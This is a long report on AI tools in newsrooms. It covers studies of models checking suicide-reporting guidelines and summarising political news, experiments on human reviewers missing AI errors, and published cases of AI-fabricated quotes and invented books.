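Models can do the tasks in the left-hand column fairly well. In *Applying language models for suicide prevention*, Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues (2025) studied 40 articles from Israel's two most widely read Hebrew newspapers. Two psychology students, GPT-4 and Claude Opus scored each article on 13 of 15 questions based on the WHO guidelines. The team left out the questions on front-page placement and images. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly.

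| Raters | Agreement on total scores |
|---|---|
| The two students | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 and each student | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Claude Opus and each student | 0.73 and 0.78 |
| GPT-4 and Claude Opus | 0.68 |

These numbers are respectable for two models that their makers replaced long ago, working in a language with far less online text than English. But they are based on total scores. If one rater objects to the headline and another to the description of the place, both give the article one point and appear to agree, so an editor can't tell from the totals which sentence to change.

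The direction of Claude's disagreement is also unclear. The paper describes Claude's lower scores as lower compliance with the guidelines. But the prompt gave a point for each breach, so Claude's average of 6.43, against 7.15 and 7.25 for the students, would mean that it found fewer breaches. The difference matters at a news desk because a missed breach gets published, while a false alarm only takes a minute to check.

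Elyoseph and colleagues propose that a trained person review whatever the model flags. That review can catch only false alarms. To find breaches the model missed, someone would also have to read some of the articles it passed.

A model can also correct the text. In *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage* (Levi-Belz and Elyoseph, 2026), a system scored and rewrote 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French. Average adherence rose from about 45% to about 85%, and a new group of human raters confirmed the improvement. This is an early result from a conference abstract, which reports no check of whether the rewritten articles kept their facts. The score would rise if the system deleted the method, the place and the cause, or added a helpline that doesn't exist. Levi-Belz and Elyoseph expect such a tool to reduce imitation, but they didn't measure its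 effect on readers.

Performance also depends on which feature a program is asked to identify. *A machine learning approach to detect potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content* tested older kinds of software, trained on 2,519 radio and television transcripts from Oregon and Washington that researchers had labelled. Programs were rated by F1 score, which combines the share of true cases that a program finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best program scored 0.90 at spotting celebrity suicides but 0.58 at choosing an item's main focus from 14 categories. The number of training examples mattered more than how hard the question seemed. Programs are therefore likely to do worse on rare kinds of story, which may be the ones that an editor most wants help with.

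Tone is harder to put on a checklist. A story about a suicide can omit the method, include the helpline and still make the death look noble. *News Media Framing of Suicide Circumstances and Gender* tries to measure stigmatising and glorifying language, and notes that most automated work has instead covered the structured parts of the reporting guidelines.

### What browsers do to political news

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) measured tone in political news on a much larger scale. They tested the tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet that summarise whatever page the reader has open. They sampled 15,000 political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 by 15 American outlets, five each on the left, in the centre and on the right. In February and March 2026,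 an automated system opened each article and pressed the browser's summary button. All three browsers returned a usable summary for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5% and neither confirmed nor contradicted 14.7%. The supported share was 88.3% for Edge, 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome. Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics. In the 90 summaries the researchers read themselves, most inaccuracies were loose wording or added background, and fewer than one sentence in a hundred contained outright invention.

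The browsers were given the article and their summaries were scored sentence by sentence, while the broadcasters' test counted whole answers and required the assistants to find their own sources. The browsers' score therefore isn't directly comparable with the 45% of assistant answers that had a significant issue in that test, though it looks far better. The summaries that the researchers read had about ten sentences each, so at 82.8% a typical summary would contain one or two sentences that the article doesn't support.

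GPT-5.2 and other software then rated the slant and emotion of every article and summary.

| Feature | Articles with the feature whose summary had less of it | Articles without it whose summary added it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 30.8% | 5.3% |
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The summaries were therefore calmer and more neutral than the journalism, but not evenly. They softened 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of those critical of them. For Democrats the figures were 34.9% and 33.3%. Edge moved 53% of right-leaning articles towards the centre and 34% of left-leaning ones, while the other two browsers treated both sides about equally. Xia and colleagues think the party difference may come from how the original articles express their views, not from bias in the software, but they can't inspect the products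 to check.

Fear is the exception. In Comet, summaries reduced fear in 17% of the articles that had it and added it to 14% of those that didn't. Some of these changes may be measurement error, because the automated ratings of fear matched human ratings only 74% of the time in a check of 25 articles and their 75 summaries. That was the lowest match for any feature, compared with 80% for anger.

The researchers also rated the writing. About 87% of the articles with clickbait or sensationalism had summaries without it, and 80% of the unclear articles had clear summaries. But 78% of the most engaging articles had less engaging summaries. An editor may welcome a calm summary of a political rant, but be less happy if residents shouted at the council for an hour and the summary says they "raised concerns". Each sentence would be accurate, but readers would not know how angry the residents were.

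The browser makes these changes after publication, when no editor can see them. A newspaper could publish the pupil's story with a helpline in the last line, and some readers could see a version without it, or with background about the death that the newspaper had deliberately left out. Xia and colleagues didn't look at suicide stories specifically, but this possibility is still a good reason to follow WHO's preference and put the helpline at the top, where a summary is perhaps less likely to drop it.

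Xia and colleagues state that they measured text, not its effect on audiences. They don't know whether people who read the summaries become less angry, trust the news more or lose interest. The parade alert shows how a text's rating and its effect can differ. It gives a street, a date and a time, and software would rate it as free of anger and fear, but a family that lives on the street might read it and decide to spend the weekend elsewhere.

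### What editors can learn about their readers

An editor at least knows the local community, but she gets little feedback on the effects of her stories. Suppose her region has about ten suicides a month. If her coverage raised that number by 13%, there would be one or two more deaths, but chance alone can produce anywhere from four to 17 in a month, so even thirty years of experience wouldn't show her whether her coverage had ever done harm. Researchers found the effect only by combining data from many months or whole countries.

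This may explain why, as Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues report, journalists in several countries have resisted the guidelines as unproven. They have seen hundreds of suicide stories, and nothing obvious happened afterwards. Elyoseph and colleagues describe an earlier study of 200 Israeli articles, in which newspapers followed only about half of the WHO's advice and most articles gave a single cause for the death. Training journalists had brought small improvements at best.

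Well-meaning editors can also misjudge how a story will affect readers. WHO advises against putting a "Myths and facts" box beside a story about suicide, because in studies of such boxes people tended to remember the myths. Many editors would include one and expect readers to remember the facts. Neither a fact-checker nor a reader with local knowledge would object, because nothing in the box is false or insensitive.

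Editors do get fast feedback on clicks. In a headline A/B test, a website shows two headlines for the same story to random groups of readers and counts how many in each group open it. An editor who guesses the winner before each test can track how often she is right. But detecting a small difference takes a large audience. To have an 80% chance of telling a click rate of 2.2% from one of 2.0%, the site would have to show each headline to about 80,000 people, more than a regional paper can manage for most stories.

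Editors also learn little from a click about what the reader did next. If the headline with "suicide" and the school's name wins the test, they learn that people want to open the story, but not how the headline affected a pupil who saw it on her phone and never clicked. An editor who sees thousands of such results and no others may gradually start to treat clicks as the effect that matters.

The editor relies on the audience she imagines for everything else, and that audience tends to resemble people she knows, as it did at the BBC before the referendum.

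### Asking a model to play the reader

A newsroom can also use a model to simulate readers' reactions. The usual method is to describe a person in the prompt, such as a 58-year-old shopkeeper on the new parade street, and ask how she would react to the headline. The newsroom repeats this with a few hundred invented people and averages the answers. This takes minutes, costs little and doesn't expose anyone to the story. It might well have shown the student journalists in the TikTok experiment that a playful script about domestic violence would offend people.

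The averages are less reliable for readers who differ more from the people best represented in the model's training data. In the test by Eriksson and colleagues, models understated how much everyday norms differ between societies, so invented readers from Algeria and Saudi Arabia would probably agree with each other more than real readers from those countries do.

An average can also hide the reactions of people at risk. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey in which about 4% of American adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year and about 1% had made plans. A representative panel of 100 readers, real or simulated, would include about four people in the first group and one in the second. If the other 96 readers find the story about the pupil sad but informative, the average will be reassuring whatever those four say. The newsroom would have to look at vulnerable readers'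 reactions separately. Asking real people requires a researcher with proper safeguards, and if the readers were simulated, nobody at the paper would know whether their answers were right.

A newsroom that wants to use simulated readers can at least test them on questions it already has answers to. It could take 100 old two-headline tests, hide the results, and have the model and two editors pick the winners. Random guessing would get about 50 right, so a score of 55 would mean very little. A good score would still only show skill at predicting clicks by the paper's own readers. If the site has published the old results, they may also be in the model's training data, and a high score could then reflect memorization.

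### When a rough forecast is enough

An editor can get a useful warning of harm from a story's wording when something in the text causes the harm and someone has counted the results of many similar stories. Descriptions of suicide methods meet both conditions. Even then, the forecast is about a population. It suggests that a country whose newspapers print such details will have more deaths than one whose newspapers don't, but an editor can't use it to tell whether anyone in her town will die. It also applies best to the places where researchers have worked, which WHO says are mostly high-income countries, so an editor in Zimbabwe has to rely on findings from elsewhere.

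Forecasts become less accurate as the effects depend more on the reader. According to WHO, people are most likely to imitate someone who resembles them, for example in age, gender or ethnicity. A model can find the dead pupil's age in the draft and reasonably infer that other teenagers are at greater risk than pensioners, but it can't predict that the story will reach a boy who sat next to the pupil, though the pupil's teacher could. For the parade, the outcome also depends on the police, the weather and who shares the alert, and the editor doesn't have 14 studies of similar parades to consult. Even for mass killings, where there is some evidence of imitation, WHO says the research is less extensive than for suicide.

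An editor can act on a rough forecast if the change takes little away from the story. Readers don't need the sentence about the method in the pupil's story, so even a small chance of preventing a death is reason enough to cut it. The parade alert is harder because any cut that would make it safer would also make it less useful. Without the street and the time, it wouldn't help residents who want to stay away.

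## Whether reviewers notice what the machine got wrong

No published experiment seems to have planted machine errors in news copy and counted how many journalists or copy editors caught. The ReelFramer newsroom study comes closest, because its makers filmed scripts that still contained the tool's faults, but it had no planted errors and no comparison group. Wang and colleagues concluded that journalists, though trained to be critical, may need extra training to be critical of AI. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports an experiment that compared AI with three professional editors, each with more than 20 years' experience, but the editors' task was to improve four Dutch business letters, not to catch a machine's mistakes.

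The best experiments therefore come from other kinds of work. They mostly test whether people accept something wrong that a machine has produced. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of how people edit scientific writing, calls this an error of commission, and uses "error of omission" for failing to notice a problem that the AI missed. In the parade story, an editor would make the first kind of error by approving an invented number of arrests, and the second by not noticing that the residents' objection is missing. The experiments provide much less evidence about errors of omission.

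### Teachers who could see the right mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran a randomised experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise in her own subject, a list that marked each of its five answers right or wrong, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The researchers attributed the score to a colleague for some teachers and to an AI grading system for others. It was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers calculated how far it was from the fair one:

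gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

| Suggested score of 5 | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

The AI label widened the gap for harsh scores by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. The confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.50, so the effect could be quite small. The label made no detectable difference for lenient scores.

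Teachers who thought the overly harsh 5 came from a colleague made only about half the correction it needed, on average, and that may be more worrying than the effect of the label. Leaving the 5 in place would have meant a gap of 3. The teachers could have worked out the fair mark by counting the right answers on the list. No group marked the same work without a suggested score, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the suggestion caused. But it suggests that a reviewer who starts from somebody else's judgment tends to stay near it, and that would apply to a human draft too.

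In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou explains the effect of the AI label: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The data support this only loosely. The teachers rated the grader's ability after choosing their own marks, so some may have been justifying those marks. On average, they also rated the AI grader as less able than the human one, even when it was harsh.

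The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues urge caution in comparing these groups because some estimates overlap. Still, the result raises doubts about giving the checking in a newsroom to whoever likes the tools best. *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* cites research in which journalists who familiarised themselves with AI understood its limits better. Both findings could be true, because someone can know that a tool makes mistakes and still fail to overrule it in a particular case.

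The Greek experiment tested whether teachers would overrule a score, not whether they could find a hidden mistake. A copy editor has to do both, usually without a list of what is right and wrong. On the other hand, the teachers had little at stake, since they marked one imaginary pupil's exercise and the researchers gave 50 cents to charity for each completed survey. They might have counted more carefully if the pupil had been real.

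Professional knowledge alone doesn't seem to give reviewers much protection against AI errors. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which doctors relied on an AI system's classification of patients and judged an ineffective treatment to be moderately effective for some of them. The doctors did no better than the lay people in the researchers' earlier study.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answer

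In the Wharton School working paper *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, participants attempted seven puzzles in which an obvious but wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

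In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have thought of the same wrong answer on their own. The share of correct answers is a better measure. The table also gives the results of the third experiment, in which some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

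| Group | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and correct ones raised it by 25. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident (77% against 65% without it), even though about half of its answers were wrong. For the same reason, a reviewer's sense that a summary is fine may be unreliable.

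With reward and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, up from 20.0% without them. Shaw and Nave combined the two, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. If feedback caused most of the improvement, a news desk would have trouble copying the result, because an editor who approves a flawed summary usually hears about it only if a reader complains.

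The second experiment gave some people 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers no more often than people without a time limit (72.3% versus 74.6%). But they got fewer puzzles right overall, and when they rejected a wrong answer, they more often replaced it with another wrong one. An editor on deadline could similarly notice that a sentence about the parade sounds odd and change it to something equally untrue.

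Shaw and Nave's participants asked a chatbot for help with a puzzle, while a news reviewer knows that her job is to look for faults, which should make her more alert. But she has to look for every kind of fault in a text that is mostly right, and the participants only had to answer one question at a time.

### When experts distrust the machine

Reviewers sometimes trust the machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but seeing case information that the AI lacked did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. An editor would make this mistake if she read a summary, skimmed the story it came from, and counted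 their agreement as two separate confirmations of the facts. If the reporter had misheard a vote count, both would contain the error.

Distrust of AI writing can also show up as a general dislike. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which people read identical academic texts with different labels and preferred those labelled as human-written, even when the label was false. A sub-editor with the same prejudice might rewrite sound sentences in an AI summary and still miss a wrong date.

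A check can also fail because the reviewer has to correct the faults she finds. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people compared figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports with the original tables, and accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. When people had to correct the figures they flagged, they were less engaged and more likely to accept wrong ones. Of these experiments, this is probably the closest to work on a news desk, because participants checked output against a source. It suggests that an editor who has to rewrite every summary she rejects will reject fewer, and that she might catch more errors if a colleague did the rewriting.

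### Four Norwegian newsrooms in an election

*The GenAI Catch-22* is the best source of evidence from real newsrooms. Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) studied how Norway's four largest news organisations (the public broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the tabloids VG and Dagbladet) used AI in the 2025 parliamentary election. They carried out 13 interviews between January and November 2025. They interviewed each organisation's AI manager twice, once before and once after the vote on 8 September, and five journalists once each.

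They chose an election because journalists are alert then, so an error that gets through would probably get through in ordinary weeks too. That is reasonable, although newsrooms are also busier during a campaign. Mari Reisjå was on study leave from her job as an NRK journalist and had previously worked for VG. This background helped her gain access and may have affected how she interpreted the interviews. Her co-author had no connection to the people they interviewed.

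In January the managers had ambitious plans, such as chatbots to answer voters' questions and software to check politicians' claims during live debates. They dropped nearly all of these before the campaign. The chatbots weren't accurate enough, and test users showed little interest in them. NRK's manager estimated that about three of the 300 claims in a debate were worth checking, and the broadcaster's fact-checking software couldn't tell which ones. NRK also scaled back an analysis of 10,000 TikTok videos, partly because nobody could go through 10,000 AI-generated fact checks by hand.

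The journalists did use AI for something less conspicuous, the quiz on each site that asked readers about policy and told them which parties they agreed with. Readers completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times, VG's 2.2 million times and TV2's 918,000 times, in an election with 3.2 million votes. The journalists at VG, Dagbladet and TV2 had never made such a quiz and had little experience of political reporting.

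TV2 gave the job to a student intern because its experienced political journalists were busy with other work. She had some political experience from outside journalism, and TV2 trained her to assess AI output critically. She used two AI tools to search the party programmes and write summaries, which she then rephrased. She asked the tool a follow-up question when something looked wrong, but didn't always do so otherwise, and the quiz ended up with four or five errors. She blamed these on her own failure to check properly or on mistakes about definitions, and said she would have preferred to do the work by hand if she'd had time.

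In another of the intern's questions, the tool had used the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument against it. She didn't know this, and the phrase looked like ordinary economics. She removed it only because she had sent the quiz round for comments and an economics journalist told her it was controversial.

The journalist in charge of NRK's quiz had more experience making one than anyone else in the study. He had planned to use AI extensively, and NRK had added parties and questions to the quiz because it expected AI to save time. But he found errors in the output, some serious, and decided correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. He gave up the tool and was left with "an insane amount of work". His experience may have allowed him to notice the errors, but NRK also used a different tool from TV2, and that tool may simply have made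 more of them.

The Dagbladet journalist gave his questions to two AI systems, compared the answers and checked the facts where they differed. This finds some errors efficiently, but two systems trained on similar text can make the same mistake, and he would then have had no reason to check it. A colleague checked his quiz before publication, but he didn't know whether that colleague had also used AI.

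Reisjå and Løvlie's study shows that a trained reviewer with a strong reason to be careful missed errors, and that one serious fault was found through luck and a good habit. It can't show that AI made the quizzes worse, because the researchers relied on what people told them instead of checking the quizzes, and they had no error counts from earlier elections, when journalists made the quizzes without AI.

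### Time, trust and knowledge

The economics journalist's help depended on three things, and Reisjå and Løvlie think AI could weaken all of them. The journalist needed time to read the quiz, which becomes scarcer if managers use AI to get more stories out of fewer people. The intern had to trust that the comment came from a colleague's own knowledge, which is harder if nobody knows who is using AI for what. And TV2 had to employ somebody who knew the politics of the wealth tax.

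The "Catch-22" in their title is that newsrooms rely on people with that knowledge to catch what AI gets wrong, but heavy use of AI may erode it. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which said that people lose skills they don't use regularly, even though the person supervising an automated system needs those skills most when it fails. For example, someone who writes summaries every day learns which facts tend to drop out when she cuts a story. If she spends five years approving summaries instead, she may become worse at noticing when a fact is missing.

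There is some evidence from medicine that using AI can weaken people's own skills. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors who had used AI in endoscopy became worse at it without the AI. In news, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Ibrahim Shehu, the Nigerian editor-in-chief, told the Reuters Institute that many young people in his newsroom "are not thinking a lot" because they want to use AI to get things done quickly. Editors complained about young reporters long before language models, so his remark is weak evidence of a change.

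The Norwegian study doesn't show lost skill either. Ten months is too short, and the intern had no knowledge of economic policy to begin with. But the study does show a newsroom giving a difficult job to a beginner, which it might not have done without AI. The newsroom could still end up without the skill, because if interns make the quizzes with a tool and experienced staff do other things, nobody learns to make a quiz well enough to check the next one.

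*On Controlled Change* (2025), a study by Tomás Dodds and his colleagues based on 13 interviews in Dutch media, is more optimistic. It describes journalists who adopt AI deliberately and in ways that preserve their professional authority. This fits some of what happened in Norway, where newsrooms tested their chatbots and dropped them when they weren't good enough. But Reisjå and Løvlie dispute the Dutch study's claim that AI can only complement expertise, because TV2 used it partly as a substitute. The two accounts may describe different decisions. Managers test a chatbot that carries the broadcaster's name because it worries them, but an intern who asks a tool about party programmes looks like someone doing research, so that use may not prompt the same scrutiny.

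### What a second reader adds

Many newsrooms add a second reader to catch errors the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the second reader really checks. Suppose, using invented rates, that a newspaper publishes 20 AI summaries a day, 10% of them have a flaw, and anyone who checks a summary misses 20% of the flaws. The paper publishes 7,300 summaries a year, of which 730 start out flawed. One reader misses 146 of them. A second reader who checks just as carefully, and whose misses are independent of the first reader's, lets through 20% of the 146, or about 29.

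If the second reader approves the summary without reading it because a colleague has initialed it, all 146 get through. The newspaper then has two approvals on record but no more protection than one reader provides. Between these extremes, the result depends on what the readers have in common.

| Second check | Flawed summaries published per year |
|---|---|
| None | 146 |
| Independent of the first | 29 |
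| Second reader checks half the items and approves the rest unread | 88 |
| Both readers have a blind spot for a tenth of all flaws | 81 |
| Second reader always trusts the first | 146 |

The blind-spot row shows the effect of reviewers sharing a background, on the assumption that neither can recognise 73 of the 730 flaws, such as a phrase that only one side of a dispute uses, and that each catches most of the others. A third reviewer with the same background would reduce the 81 missed flaws only to about 74. One with different knowledge, like the economics journalist at TV2, could help much more.

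### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The calculation also assumes that readers miss the same share of flaws no matter how many there are. But they probably miss a larger share when flaws are rare. Psychologists have found this effect in people who search images for targets such as weapons in luggage.

One reason is that following up a doubt becomes less rewarding. Suppose the editor doubts 80% of flawed summaries and 10% of sound ones. If 100 of every 1,000 summaries are flawed, she will doubt about 170 and be right about 80, so nearly half of her phone calls or searches will find something. If only five are flawed, she will doubt about 104 and be right about four. After twenty fruitless calls in a row, most people would start to ignore their doubts.

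If she follows up only half of her doubts, she will catch two of the five flawed summaries and publish three. With the worse tool, she would have caught 80 of 100 and published 20. Readers are still much better off with the more accurate tool, even though the editor catches 40% of its errors rather than 80%. But a manager who sees her approve 998 of 1,000 summaries may think that she is wasting her time, or that she is catching every error.

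Reviewers can also get out of the habit of checking the evidence. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, told the Reuters Institute that "it is very easy not to open the citation snippets" an AI tool provides. If the last fifty citations were correct, skipping the next one is understandable and usually harmless.

### Cultural mistakes without an answer key

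The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers: the exercise deserved 8, and the ball costs five cents. An editor who wonders whether "march" will offend the parade's organisers has no known right answer to check her judgment against, so the results apply to her differently.

The tendency to stay near a suggested answer probably carries over to editing. The Greek teachers stayed too close to the suggested score of 5 even though they could count the correct answers. An editor who reads "march" in a draft would have to think of "parade" herself, with no list to check the draft against. The AI label had a larger effect on humanities teachers than on the whole sample, which hints that people defer more when the standards are less clear. But this is a subgroup comparison, and the humanities teachers had the same kind of list as everyone else.

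The main remedy is harder to apply to cultural judgments. Shaw and Nave's participants improved when they earned money for correct answers and immediately learned how they had done. A newspaper can tell an editor that she missed a wrong date, but it may never learn that a phrase made some readers feel unwelcome. Complaints are a poor substitute because not everyone who feels unwelcome complains, and one community may complain more readily than another.

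The radiologists' results are more encouraging. Extra information about the case helped them when the AI's prediction didn't, and cultural knowledge is often this kind of information. For example, the reporter could tell the editor why the story shouldn't name the baker's shop, or that only the parade's opponents call it a "march". The editor could then check for something specific instead of relying on a vague feeling that the text might be wrong.

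A newspaper could also create a partial answer key for its own editors by asking people from both communities to mark phrases they find loaded in old stories. It could then put some of those phrases into practice summaries and count how many the editors notice. It would have to count false alarms too, because otherwise an editor who flagged every sentence would get a perfect score. Where the two communities disagree about a phrase, the test can show whether an editor noticed that it required a decision, but not whether she decided correctly.

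## Published mistakes and where the check failed

Mistakes that reached readers are rougher evidence than experiments, but they come from real newsrooms. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such mistakes in the British trade publication Press Gazette, had 30 entries by 18 September 2026. The best-known cases, some of which are not on the list, went wrong at different points. In some, nobody read the AI-generated text before it was published. In others, a journalist used the text and missed the fault, or an editor approved an article without knowing that AI had helped to write it.

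### Text that nobody read

In October 2023, Microsoft's news site carried a Guardian report about a young woman whose body police had found at a school in Sydney. Microsoft's software put a poll beside it asking readers whether they thought the cause of death was murder, accident or suicide. Some readers assumed the poll was the Guardian's work, and at least one wanted a reporter named on the story to be sacked. After the Guardian's chief executive complained to Microsoft's president, Microsoft said it had turned off its automated polls on all news articles.

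The poll contained no false statement for a fact-checker to correct, but almost anyone who glanced at it would have stopped it. The Guardian's editors couldn't, because Microsoft added the poll after they had finished. Microsoft responded by restricting the tool rather than hiring a reviewer. Banning polls only beside reports of deaths would have kept the feature for sport and films, but the software would have had to recognise those reports reliably.

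The Los Angeles Times had a similar problem in March 2025 with Insights, a tool that labelled the political leaning of opinion pieces and generated opposing views. Editors didn't review its output before publication. One column, by Gustavo Arellano, was about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, California. The "different views" generated for it included the point that some local accounts had presented the 1920s Klan as white Protestants' response to social change more than as a movement driven by hate. The paper removed Insights from that column but kept it on others.

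Arellano said the tool had got this right, since people in the area had long played down the Klan. The sentence arguably described accurately how people excused the Klan, but as an opposing view to a column against the Klan, it looked like a defence. An editor could have fixed that by moving or cutting the sentence. Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University and had his students build a comparable tool, told TheWrap that newsrooms should work out beforehand what might go wrong and block it. Here, that would have meant realising that some subjects don't suit an automatic opposing view, which isn't hard to foresee for the Klan but is harder for a dispute over a parade.

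In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had used AI to write it for King Features, a company that supplies ready-made pages to newspapers. The Sun-Times admitted that its editorial team hadn't reviewed the section before publication. The Inquirer's newsroom wasn't involved in producing it either, and it wasn't clear who at King Features was responsible for editing the freelancer's work, according to Bauder (2025). Each of the three companies could have assumed that another had checked the list. Looking up one of the invented titles would have shown that the book didn't exist. The Sun-Times now requires bought-in material to meet its own standards and carry a label.

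### Errors that got past a journalist

The New York Times lets its journalists use AI for research but not to write articles. Zach Seward, who runs its AI work, told TheWrap that such research didn't raise the ethical questions people ask about AI writing. In April 2026, though, AI output from research ended up in a story about Canadian politics. The story quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative opposition leader, calling members of parliament who had switched parties "turncoats" and telling them to resign that night. The paper explained in an editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked.

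In the real speech, which the corrected article quotes, Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who changes parties. The invented version kept his general position but made him sound angrier and changed what he was asking for. Someone who followed Canadian politics might have found it more believable because it fitted Poilievre's views. The reporter was the paper's Canada bureau chief, so the desk had local knowledge, but the only dependable check was to find the speech.

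The story ran on page A7 of the print edition on 14 April, and the paper corrected it on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. A reader seems to have spotted the error by 15 April, since Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* traces the discovery to a Bluesky reply that day. The correction note doesn't mention an editor, so it's unclear whether anyone besides the reporter was supposed to compare the quotation with the speech. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Times later emailed its freelancers a reminder of what they must not submit. The reminder wouldn't have prevented this error, which a staff reporter made, but the Times had also dropped a freelance critic in March after his AI tool put parts of a Guardian review into his own.

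The American technology site Ars Technica reacted much faster in February 2026. Its retraction, quoted by MediaPost, shows that a story with invented quotations was online for one hour and 42 minutes. The reporter, who was ill, had pasted a software engineer's blog post into ChatGPT and mistaken the resulting paraphrases for the engineer's own words. Ars has since banned the use of AI tools to extract or summarise anything it attributes to a named person, even as a paraphrase. Such a rule would also have prohibited the Poilievre quotation, and it doesn't rely on the reporter to recognise doubtful results. But Ars already had a rule against publishing unlabelled AI-generated material, which the reporter broke by mistake.

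In May 2026, the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article about an economic advisers' report on protecting drinking water. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) reports that the article contained invented people, quotations and passages. According to Tobitt, the reporter had meant an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received that article and made up the results. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs and corrected two quotations.

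Editor-in-chief Tom Jensen said the article had clearly broken two rules, one against letting AI write articles and one requiring a journalist to process whatever a tool returns. By his account, the human work that should have come before the final check hadn't happened. It isn't known how closely an editor read the article afterwards. An editor could have found the problem by looking up any of the invented experts, but a story full of expert quotations tends to look well reported.

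Berlingske suspended the reporter and had an outside consultant check the reporter's other articles since the start of the year. The consultant found no more AI errors, but did find small mistakes unrelated to AI in four articles. Newspapers rarely audit ordinary copy this way, so it's hard to say whether four is a lot. The reporter returned to work in June.

CNET, another American technology site, provides one of the few counts of AI-drafted articles that needed correction. Starting in November 2022, it published 77 short explainers on personal finance that its own AI tool had drafted. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After one explainer drew criticism for factual errors, CNET audited them all and corrected 41, or 53%. Its editor-in-chief said that only a small number needed substantial correction and that several others had minor faults, such as transposed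 numbers or incomplete company names. A transposed number may not be minor in an article about loans, however. The tool is old, and CNET reported no similar audit of explainers written without it. Still, editors had worked on all 77, so having a person edit the drafts was not enough to keep errors out.

### Editors who didn't know about the AI

In August 2026, the Financial Times published a column on American tariffs by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann. Three days later the newspaper added a note explaining that AI had condensed a longer draft before the FT received it, which the FT's editorial code forbids. Readers had already complained in the comments that the column sounded machine-written, according to Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article*.

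The note reports no factual error, and the FT's editors may have judged the argument well. But they presumably saw only the shortened version, so they couldn't have noticed if the software had dropped a qualification from the original. Yu's team found such losses when models shortened news articles. An editor who knows that AI has condensed a column can at least ask to see the full text.

Not every newspaper would call this a failure. Less than two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying it was his genuine opinion. Tobitt lists both columns. The two papers responded differently because their rules differ, and contributors don't always know the rules. In March 2026, the Australian site Crikey took down four articles by one contributor because she had used ChatGPT, then admitted that it hadn't sent her its guidelines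 before she submitted the latest article.

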